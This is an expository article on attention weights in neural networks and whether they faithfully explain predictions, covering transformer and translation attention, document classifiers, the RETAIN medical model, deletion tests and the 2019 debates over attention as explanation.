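# Attention as a neural network's report on its own processing

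## What does it mean for a network to report on itself through attention?

Attention is a step in the computation of many neural networks, the programs behind machine translation, chatbots and much image recognition. At that step, the network gives each element of its input, such as a word or an image patch, an attention weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that element enters the next step. The weights at one step sum to 1. Researchers first used attention to help translation programs match words between two languages. Because each weight belongs to a particular word or patch, people also began to use the weights as a running account of what the network was doing.

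"Report" is a figure of speech here. The network computes attention weights because the next step uses them, and people log and interpret them. An attention weight is a tracking signal when an observer uses it to follow one input through the computation. An attention map shows the weights over the words or image regions they belong to.

### Why the inner numbers are hard to read

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines it with stored numbers (the parameters) and passes a new vector to the next layer. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody decides what any single parameter should represent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people design how a model learns but not what it learns.

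Some neurons, meaning single numbers in a layer's vector, stand for roughly one thing, which makes them easy to label. Researchers in the 2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues imagine a clearer case, a neuron that is large whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. But a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, so an observer can learn little from one neuron's value about which of its features is present.

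An attention weight avoids part of this trouble because it has a fixed scale and belongs to a known position, such as the seventh word. It is harder to determine what the weight's size means.

### How the weights arise

A modern network cuts its input into tokens, such as word pieces or encoded image patches, and turns each token into a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the form of attention that most later work builds on. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It matches queries against keys to set weights, then uses those weights to mix the values.

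Take the query of one token. The network forms its dot product with the key of every token (multiply the two vectors component by component, then add up), which yields one score per token. It divides each score by the square root of d_k, the number of components in a key. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Those results are the attention weights. Finally the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. For all queries at once, stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, with the keys in K and the values in V:

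$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score then rises to 3, the second token's weight drops from 0.24 to 0.11, although its own score has not changed. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a low weight may reflect another token's high score more than anything about the token itself.

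Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k also affects the attention weights. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Without the division, vectors with 64 components typically produce scores with a magnitude of around 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores would give one token nearly 3,000 times the weight of the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training works poorly in that range because the gradients of softmax (the slopes that training follows) become extremely small.

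Each set of the three matrices makes one attention head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each layer because a single head would average away distinctions that several can preserve. Their network, the transformer, alternates attention with feed-forward layers that process each position separately. It had six layers to encode the source sentence and six to produce the translation. Transformers now underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Even in the small original, each encoder head computes 400 weights for a sentence of 20 tokens, one for every ordered pair of tokens, so the encoder's 48 heads compute 19,200. People who show "the attention" of a transformer have therefore selected some of these weights or averaged them.

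The attention formula is the same wherever the vectors come from. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In a transformer used for translation, some layers take their queries from the partial translation and their keys and values from the source sentence. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can use the same operation to weight image patches as it produces a word.

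### Explanations built in and explanations added later

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability only as a "side benefit" of their design. They looked at the weights of individual heads and found that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for newcomers, gave attention a more official role.

Methods of explanation can be sorted into three families. Visualization methods highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output, either by sending a signal backwards through the network or by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. Both are called post-hoc methods because people usually apply them to a network that was not designed to explain itself. Intrinsic methods are part of the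 network's design or training, so the network produces an explanation along with its answer.

Their argument for intrinsic methods is that a network can learn to explain as well as to answer, and that training can improve both. In the general form they give, training minimizes the average over examples of

$$\alpha\,L(y,y')+L(e,e')$$

where the first term measures the error in the answer, the second measures the error in the explanation, and α sets the balance between them. The price is a harder training problem, more computing power and, often, a collection of explanations that people have written or marked by hand. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, draw a similar line and doubt that training for both at once is easy, partly because researchers have not settled what "interpretability" means.

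Attention fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Ras and colleagues count it as intrinsic, alongside joint training on an explanation task, and it meets the definition because the network computes the weights on the way to the answer. But an ordinary attention layer is trained on only the first term of the formula, which favours whatever weights help the answer, whether or not they make sense to a person. So the argument that intrinsic methods can *learn* to explain well does not support plain attention. Its advantage is that the network uses the weights to compute the answer, while it may not use a text explanation from an added component.

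### Single-modal weighting and multi-modal interaction

In their guide, Ras and colleagues distinguish and name two uses of attention. Single-modal weighting is attention over one kind of input, which people read as a record of the elements the network used. Their main example is a network that translates an English sentence into Dutch. It computes a weight for every pair of source word and output word, and a practitioner can plot the weights as a heatmap during training. They claim that the heatmap shows directly how important each input is to the output, and that it can help reveal a network's use of undesirable correlations in its data. They concede that checking individual predictions becomes cumbersome as inputs grow.

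The heatmap shows the size of each weight but not its sign, as they claim, because softmax never produces a negative number. In "not a good film", an attention map can put a large weight on "good", but it can't show whether the word is evidence for or against a favourable verdict. Some post-hoc methods do mark evidence against an answer.

Multi-modal interaction is attention that relates different kinds of input, often in several steps or with an added explanation task. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a definition of a modality as a way in which something happens or is experienced. Common examples are text, images and sound. Ras and colleagues cite a model by Park and colleagues for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. The model gives its answer along with a written justification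 and the image region that supports it. Ras and colleagues also cite a model by Mascharka and colleagues that breaks visual reasoning into modules that pass attention masks to one another. An observer can watch the weighted region shift as the network processes the parts of a question.

Ras and colleagues argue that combining several attention mechanisms with supplementary tasks makes a model more interpretable and lets its builders tailor its explanations to the field where it is used, but also makes the system more complex. A network that takes two kinds of input also raises questions that a text-only network doesn't. Rodis and colleagues include among these which modality most affected the prediction and how the network fused the two. For example, a visual question answering (VQA) system that answers "yellow" to a question about a banana may have used the picture or only the word "banana".

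### What a report could show

Suppose a network labels the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive, and one attention head puts a weight of 0.6 on "superb". That weight is a record of reading in the narrow sense that 60 percent of the mix in this head at this step came from the position of "superb".

Whether "superb" changed the answer is a separate question, and answering it requires removing the word and running the network again. The label might well stay positive if "but the acting is" was enough to produce it.

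Attention weights also don't show what steps the network took. The network may have used "but" to let the second clause outweigh the first, or it may have counted cheerful and gloomy words. The weight on "superb" is compatible with both, and so is a change of label when the word is removed. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that methods which score inputs show which ones matter but not how the network processes them, and that two networks with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways. Evidence about steps has to come from changing the inner parts of the network and observing the effect. Single-modal weighting records, at best, what the network read. Designs like the one that passes masks between modules aim to report the steps, so they have to meet that more demanding standard.

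### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, while plausibility is how right it looks to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with none.

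Testing an explanation on users does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight is arbitrary. A faithful explanation can also look mistaken. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues point out that a heatmap reflects how the classifier reaches its decision. If a network recognizes an object by its usual background, a faithful map will highlight the background. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

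The common way to measure it is the deletion test: remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important, measure how much the output changes, and compare that with removing random inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, give the basic quantity under the name comprehensiveness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Here m(x)_j is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j for the input x, and x∖r is the same input without the marked words r. If removing the marked words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, the score is 0.50. If removing the same number of random words lowers it to 0.45, the marked words are barely more important to the prediction than random ones. A companion measure, sufficiency, tests whether the marked words alone are enough to support the prediction.

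Samek and colleagues ran an early version on images. They replaced small squares of pixels with random values, starting with the squares that a heatmap ranked highest, until they had altered 15.7 percent of each picture. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared the results with replacing squares in random order. On one collection, maps based on the network's gradients did worse than the random order. The study tested post-hoc heatmaps rather than attention maps, but this result is a useful warning for both.

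The deletion test has two weaknesses. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that these models are not trained to interpret images with missing pixels, so the output may change just because the image is unfamiliar. Ras and colleagues describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues, who remove the same share of pixels from the training images and train a new network on them. This addresses the unfamiliarity, but the result applies to the new network, not the one whose explanation was in doubt. Deletion can also miss redundant inputs. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either one may not change the output, even though the network used both.

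### How an exact number can mislead

An attention weight is a number the network actually multiplied a value by, not an estimate. This is probably why attention maps seem more trustworthy than explanations computed afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reject trusting a method without testing it just because it is called "inherently interpretable". They argue that this claim needs the same tests as any other, and they use attention as their example.

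The architecture gives three reasons to be cautious about reading attention weights as a report. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "superb" already contains information from the other words, so a later layer's weight on that position is partly a weight on those words too. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing likely explains why attention weights often fail as explanations. Attention also multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5. Finally, each transformer layer adds the result of attention to the vector that came in, so information can bypass the attention step without showing up in any weight.

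Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) repeats the central objection for vision-language models, that the weights can shift without changing the output much. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) observes that people still use the weights, mostly as a practical tool for debugging and analysis.

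## How does a weight on each input record what the network reads?

Attention was first developed to fix a problem in machine translation. In 2014, a neural translation program used an encoder to turn the source sentence into a vector and a decoder to produce the translation from that vector one word at a time. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was the cause. They kept a vector for every source word and had the decoder take a new weighted mix of these vectors before producing each word. Readable weights were a by-product of this design.

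### One row of weights for each translated word

Both parts of the system are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a vector, called the state, from each step to the next. The encoder runs one network over the source sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states at each word into a single vector called an annotation. The annotation h_j of the j-th word contains some information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the words near position j, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best.

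To produce the i-th word of the translation, the decoder takes its previous state s_{i−1} and computes a score for every source position:

$$e_{ij}=v^{\top}\tanh\left(Ws_{i-1}+Uh_j\right)$$

W and U are learned matrices and v is a learned vector. The function tanh squeezes each component of the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and v turns the result into one number. This is additive attention: the network adds the two transformed vectors, where a transformer would take the dot product of a query and a key. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights α_{ij}, and the weights mix the annotations into a context vector c_i:

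$$c_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j$$

The decoder computes its new state from the old state, the word it has just produced and the context vector, then uses the new state to predict the next word. In transformer terms, the decoder state is the query, and each annotation is both key and value.

The network learns from pairs of sentences, without labels showing which French word goes with which English one. Every step in the calculation is differentiable, so the training signal passes back through the attention weights and adjusts the scoring function along with the rest of the network.

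Bahdanau and colleagues trained the system on 348 million words of English and French and compared it with a fixed-vector network trained on the same data. They scored both with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the attention network scored 26.75 and the fixed-vector network 17.82. An attention network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. The attention network trained on the longer sentences showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. The fixed-vector network tended to make mistakes late in a sentence. It translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" as "based on his state of health", which suggests it had lost track of the details.

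The weights form a grid, with the source words along one side and the translated words along the other. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted such grids and read them as word alignments. Most of the large weights lie near the diagonal because English and French word order is often the same. French reverses "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", so the weights move ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then back one word at a time. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man" to produce "l'". Both words are relevant because the form of the French article depends on the noun, a dependence that a strict one-to-one alignment would have missed.

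This is good evidence of plausibility but weak evidence of faithfulness. The plots cover four sentences, three of them chosen at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, and were judged by whether they matched intuition. The study did not test whether changing the weights changed the translation. Translation also suits this kind of reading unusually well. A translated word usually has a counterpart in the source, unlike the label "positive" on a film review, so anyone who knows both languages can check the grid.

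### What a log of the weights holds

Suppose the decoder is about to produce "zone", and its scores are 2 for "Area", 1 for "Economic" and 0 for "European". These are the scores from the earlier softmax example, so the weights are again about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The real annotations have 2,000 components, but two are enough to show the next step. Let the annotations be (1, 0) for "Area", (0, 1) for "Economic" and (1, 1) for "European". Then the context vector is

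$$0.67\,(1,0)+0.24\,(0,1)+0.09\,(1,1)=(0.76,\ 0.33)$$

and this pair of numbers is all that the decoder receives from the source sentence at this step. If the same three scores come up in a different order for the next two words, a log of the phrase would look like this:

| Word produced | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| économique | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
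| européenne | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not. Over the three steps, the weights on "Economic" total 1.15 and those on "Area" total 0.85. Reading down a column shows when the network drew on one source word and how heavily, which makes it the simplest way to use attention weights as tracking signals. A translator might take a column of small numbers as a sign that the program has skipped a word.

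The log leaves out the scores, so a reader can't tell how well each input matched in absolute terms. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so −8, −9 and −10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The row for "zone" would look the same whether "Area" was an excellent match or the least bad of three poor ones.

Bahdanau and colleagues thought that computing a weight for every pair of words was manageable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but could limit the method's use for other tasks.

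### Attention in document classification

A program that labels a document produces one answer instead of a sequence of words, so it has no changing decoder state to use as a query. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, replaced the state with a learned vector. Their network computes an annotation h_t for each word in a sentence, much as the translation encoder does, and then

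$$u_t=\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad \alpha_t=\text{softmax}_t(u_t^{\top}u_w),\qquad s=\sum_t\alpha_th_t$$

The vector u_w starts at random and is learned during training. It serves as the same query for every sentence, roughly "which word is informative?" The result s is a vector for the sentence. The network then repeats the procedure at the sentence level. It computes annotations for the sentences, compares them with a second learned vector, and mixes them into a vector for the document, which it uses to predict the label.

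Each word has a weight within its sentence, and each sentence has a weight within the document. To show both at once, Yang and colleagues coloured each word by its weight times the square root of its sentence's weight. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a sentence with a weight of 0.04 gets a colour value of 0.10, while the plain product would be 0.02. Attention maps therefore sometimes show values calculated from the weights rather than the weights themselves. Yang and colleagues chose the square root to keep notable words in minor sentences visible, which is reasonable, but readers who treat the colours as shares of the document will overrate those words.

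On six collections of reviews and questions, the network beat the best earlier systems, but much of the gain came from its two-level structure rather than the weights. On Yelp restaurant reviews from 2013, the best earlier system predicted the star rating correctly 65.1 percent of the time. The two-level network reached 67.0 percent with a plain average of its vectors, which weights every word and sentence equally, and 68.2 percent with learned weights. Across all six collections, learned weights added between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points over the average. Because the network does nearly as well without them, there is reason for caution in treating a map of the weights as the main basis for the decision.

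Yang and colleagues collected the weights that "good" received across the Yelp test reviews and sorted them by star rating. The weights cluster near the bottom of the scale in one-star reviews and rise with the rating. "Bad" shows the opposite trend. The same word gets different weights in different contexts, so the network does more than look up a fixed importance for each word. But the weights in a sentence have to sum to 1, so "good" can also get a higher weight just because its sentence is short, and the plots separate reviews by rating, not by sentence length.

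The query can also come from the user. The sentence "The appetizers are ok, but the service is slow" is favourable about taste and unfavourable about service. In *Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, Wang (2016) fed a recurrent network both the sentence and the aspect to be judged, so that its attention could focus on different words for different aspects. A log from such a system is easier to interpret than one from a standing query, because the reader knows which aspect the network was supposed to attend to.

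In *Importance of Self-Attention for Sentiment Analysis*, Letarte, Paradis and colleagues (2018) also examined a grid of weights on word pairs. Their classifier was built around self-attention with a single attention head, so each layer had only one grid to inspect. When the network sorted news by topic, the large weights formed columns, because many words put weight on the same few key terms, however far away. For one article, the notable pairs included "microsoft" with "class-action", and the network correctly chose "Business" where a version without attention chose "Sci/Tech". When the network predicted review ratings, the large weights gathered near the diagonal, on pairs of neighbouring words such as "never" and "disappointed". Excluding one unusual dataset, 63 percent of the weight in the review grids fell within three words of the diagonal, compared with 16 percent in the topic grids.

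They also trained versions of each network with an ordinary layer in place of attention. Attention improved accuracy by around 2 percent on reviews and not at all on topics, so the columns in the topic grids are a readable record of a step the classifier did not need. The odd collection, Yelp reviews labeled only positive or negative, is consistent with these results. The smaller of their two networks did not develop the diagonal pattern there, and attention lowered its error rate by only 0.13 percentage points. Letarte and colleagues could not explain the missing pattern, since the reviews come from a larger set on which it did appear.

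None of these studies settles whether the weights on particular words affect the classifier's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested this by altering the weights in trained classifiers.

### Why the weights have no sign

The large weight between "never" and "disappointed" shows that the network mixed one word's vector into the other's. The idea that the pair counted in favour of five stars comes from the reader's knowledge of English, not from the weight.

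Attention weights cannot show that an input counts against the answer, because softmax turns even a score of −3 into a positive weight. A low weight means only that little of that input entered the weighted sum.

The direction of an input's effect depends on the vector that the weight multiplies and on what the network does afterwards. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each word's weight by a number for that word and adds up the results, and a positive total means a good review. Let "superb" and "dull" each have a weight of 0.67, with numbers of 3 and −3. Then "superb" adds about 2 and "dull" subtracts about 2, but the attention map would look the same in both cases.

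In the Yelp plots, "good" gets low weights in one-star reviews. This shows only that less of the vector at "good" went into the sentence vector. A reader could mistake it for proof that the network treats the word there as evidence of a bad meal, as in "not good", but the network may have taken its evidence from "not" or from another word.

The signs of contributions matter. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) studies networks that turn two sentences into vectors and compare them to judge their similarity. The method splits the similarity score into signed contributions from pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. Over 1,000 test examples, 38 percent of the contributions at layer 11 of one such network were negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence, and its contribution lowered the similarity score. At the network's output, though, 95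 percent of the contributions were positive and the effect of "poorly" no longer showed. So even a method that produces signs may miss the evidence against an answer if people apply it at the wrong layer.

### RETAIN and the exact contribution of an input

A doctor who sees a high predicted risk of heart failure will want to know which entries in the patient's record raised or lowered it. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a network that makes this possible to calculate. A patient's record is a sequence of visits, and each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. The input x_{jk} is 1 if code k appears in visit j, and 0 otherwise.

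In the translation network, a recurrent encoder blends each word with its neighbours before attention begins, so each weight applies to more than one word. RETAIN instead keeps the representation of each visit simple and uses recurrent networks to compute the weights.

1. Each code k has a learned vector E_k. The vector v_j for a visit is the sum of the vectors of its codes, with nothing from any other visit.
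2. One recurrent network runs over the visits from the latest to the earliest, and a softmax turns its results into an attention weight α_j for each visit.
3. A second recurrent network, also running backwards in time, produces a vector β_j for each visit, which scales the components of v_j separately. Choi and colleagues call these numbers attention weights too, but they come from tanh, so they lie between −1 and 1 and don't sum to 1.
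4. The network multiplies v_j by β_j component by component (written ⊙), multiplies the result by α_j, and adds up the visits to get a context vector c.
5. It takes the dot product of c with a learned vector w and adds a constant b. The logistic function turns this score z into a probability of heart failure.

The contribution of a single code follows by substitution. Start from the score and put in the definition of c, then the definition of v_j:

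$$z=w^{\top}\sum_j\alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j)+b$$

$$z=\sum_j\sum_k\underbrace{\alpha_j\,w^{\top}(\beta_j\odot E_k)\,x_{jk}}_{\omega_{jk}}+b$$

The score splits into one term per code per visit, as in the second line, because every operation between the code vectors and the score is a multiplication or a sum. The term ω_{jk} is the contribution of code k in visit j. The contributions and the constant add up to exactly the score. Because z is the logarithm of the odds, a contribution of 0.7 multiplies the odds of heart failure by about 2.

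A made-up example shows how this differs from reading α_j alone. Let a visit have an attention weight of 0.5, with β = (0.8, −0.5) and w = (2, 1). The visit contains a code for heart valve disease with the vector (1, 0.4) and a code for a medication with the vector (−0.5, 0.8). The first contributes 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2) = 0.7. The second contributes 0.5 × (−2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4) = −0.6. Both codes have the same attention weight, but the first raises the score and the second lowers it by nearly as much, because w, β and the code vectors determine the sign of each contribution and α only scales it.

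The visit as a whole adds 0.1 to the score. Another visit with the same β, an attention weight of 0.2 and only the heart valve code would add 0.28. By Choi and colleagues' own formula, then, α is not a safe guide to which visit matters. They write, however, that the largest α picks out the visits that contribute most, and that the trouble with α alone is that it does not show why a visit matters.

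Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from the American health system Sutter Health, covering 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. RETAIN scored 0.8705, an ordinary recurrent network 0.8706, and logistic regression, a standard and readable statistical method, 0.79. RETAIN's readable design did not reduce accuracy on this task, although it needed about 30 passes through the training data, compared with about 10 for the ordinary network. A version with visit weights but no β scored 0.8717, so the β vectors evidently do not improve accuracy here, but Choi and colleagues argue that a single weight per visit is too coarse for medicine, since a patient often receives several codes at once.

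Choi and colleagues illustrate the contributions with one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and then a diagnosis of heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7 percent, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When the researchers added two medications for irregular heartbeat to the record, both made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell to 21.7 percent. They take this as a hint that proper medication lowers a patient's risk. The calculation can't support that conclusion, because the contributions are exact only for the network's score, and the network learned from past records in which the patients who got these drugs may have differed in other ways.

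The formula is also exact only for fixed α and β, and both depend on the record. In the medication example, the new codes also shrank the positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, so part of the drugs' effect appears under other codes. In a second experiment, the researchers fed the same patient's visits to the network in reverse order, and the predicted risk dropped from 24.7 to 9.0 percent. The codes were the same, and a visit's vector v_j does not depend on when the visit took place, so the entire drop must have come through α and β. RETAIN's contributions therefore show exactly how the network added up its score, but not how much the score would change if a code were missing, and a deletion test could rank the codes differently.

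The substitution works because RETAIN has a single round of weighting and only multiplication and addition between the codes and the score. A transformer has many heads and layers with other operations in between, so its weights cannot be converted into contributions this way. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) regard the usual shortcut of averaging the weights over all heads as unreliable. Their method removes tokens from a set of examples, measures the effect on the output, and uses the results to learn how much each head's weights should count. It performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for each new text, with much less computation.

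## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Most text classifiers with attention have a recurrent encoder before the attention layer, so nobody can calculate exact contributions for them as Choi and colleagues did for RETAIN. People drew attention maps for these classifiers anyway and took the heavily weighted words as the reason for the label. Two groups independently tested this practice in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace examined whether the weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. Serrano and Smith erased weights and counted how many they had to erase before the decision changed. Both groups found that the weights were at best a noisy indicator of importance. Six months after Jain and Wallace's paper, a reply disputed what their experiments had proved.

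### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge notes. They also trained networks to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main design had a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one attention layer and an output layer. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. The gradient ranking orders words by how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out ranking orders them by how much the output changes when the network runs again without that word.

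They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, no mixing of words |
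|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the two labels that the network could predict. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced the recurrent encoder with a layer that transforms each word separately. Agreement rose sharply. They suspected that agreement had been low because of the way a recurrent encoder mixes the words.

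Kendall's τ counts disagreements among dozens of unimportant words as heavily as disagreements among the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness but pointed out that the resulting noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was usually higher than either measure's agreement with attention. They left open the possibility that attention weights are highest on the same few words that the other measures rank at the top.

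A harder objection is that nobody knows which ranking is right. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that a low correlation between importance rankings is uninformative for this reason. The measures also differ in what they capture, since a gradient computed with fixed attention leaves out any effect a word has through the weights, while leave-one-out includes it. Jain and Wallace thought that poor agreement with both measures should worry anyone who relies on attention maps, though they did not treat either measure as the truth.

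### Finding other weights for the same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the text and the encoder's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output barely changed, even when a single word had originally had a large weight.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets put weight on entirely different words. On many texts, the difference was close to that maximum.

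In one example, the network gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original map highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a map that highlights either one is misleading.

The discharge notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that kept the predictions the same. The researchers think this is because a few words in such a note are almost enough to identify the disease, so shifting attention away from them removes the evidence for the prediction.

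### Why very different weights can work

Suppose a text has two words, "waste" and "was", and the encoder gives them the vectors h₁ and h₂. The weights are α and 1 − α. If someone changes α to α′, the context vector changes by

$$c'-c=(\alpha'-\alpha)\,(h_1-h_2)$$

The change depends on the difference between the two vectors as well as the difference between the weights. If h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal, even completely reversing the weights has almost no effect.

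In the first example, the encoder processes each word separately, representing "waste" as (1, 0) and "was" as (0, 1). Attention weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.1 on "was" give the context vector (0.9, 0.1), and swapping them gives (0.1, 0.9). The output layer multiplies the first component by −4, adds the second and applies the logistic function. The probability of a positive review is 0.03 with the original weights and 0.62 with the swapped ones.

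A recurrent encoder passes information along the sentence, so its two vectors might be similar, such as (0.61, 0.40) and (0.59, 0.41). The same weights now give a context vector of (0.608, 0.401), and swapping them gives (0.592, 0.409). The resulting probabilities are 0.116 and 0.124, a difference within Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01. For any number of words, if all the encoder's vectors lie within a distance r of some point, every weighted average of them does too. Changing the weights therefore can't move the context vector by more than 2r.

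With such an encoder, the map that highlights "was" may point to a vector that contains the evidence from "waste".

Different weights can also give the same prediction when the vectors are not alike. A classifier with two labels turns the context vector into a single score, which is a weighted average of one number per word. If those numbers are 4, 2 and 0, the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 3, and so do 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The film reviews have 179 words on average, so a great many sets of weights give the same score. When a prediction is confident, even weights that give different scores can produce nearly the same probability, because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. Scores of 5 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9999, which the search would have accepted as the same prediction.

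### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith started with the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, which weights words within sentences and then sentences within a document. They also built a flat version with one attention layer over all the words. The task was to sort reviews or questions into five or ten classes.

For each document, Serrano and Smith set some of the final attention layer's weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the label. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the largest and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaling keeps the context vector at about the size the output layer was trained on. Because the encoder has already run, the test measures the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the words themselves. Serrano and Smith regard this as the minimum standard that attention should meet.

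Erasing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random weight did, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close in size. But the predicted label seldom changed. For the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder, neither erasure changed the label in 84 to 90 percent of documents, although this network typically weighted ten or fewer sentences.

Redundancy may partly explain this, since several sentences of a question can each show that it is about sport. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes the same problem for larger parts of a network.

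Serrano and Smith's next test avoids this problem by removing weights together. They erased weights from the largest downwards until the label changed, then repeated this in other orders. A good ranking should change the label after few erasures. Attention often did better than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients did better still. A weight's gradient measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the decision. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order changed the label first on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

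Many predicted labels changed only after most of the attention weights were removed, especially in the flat networks, which assign weights to hundreds of words. An explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

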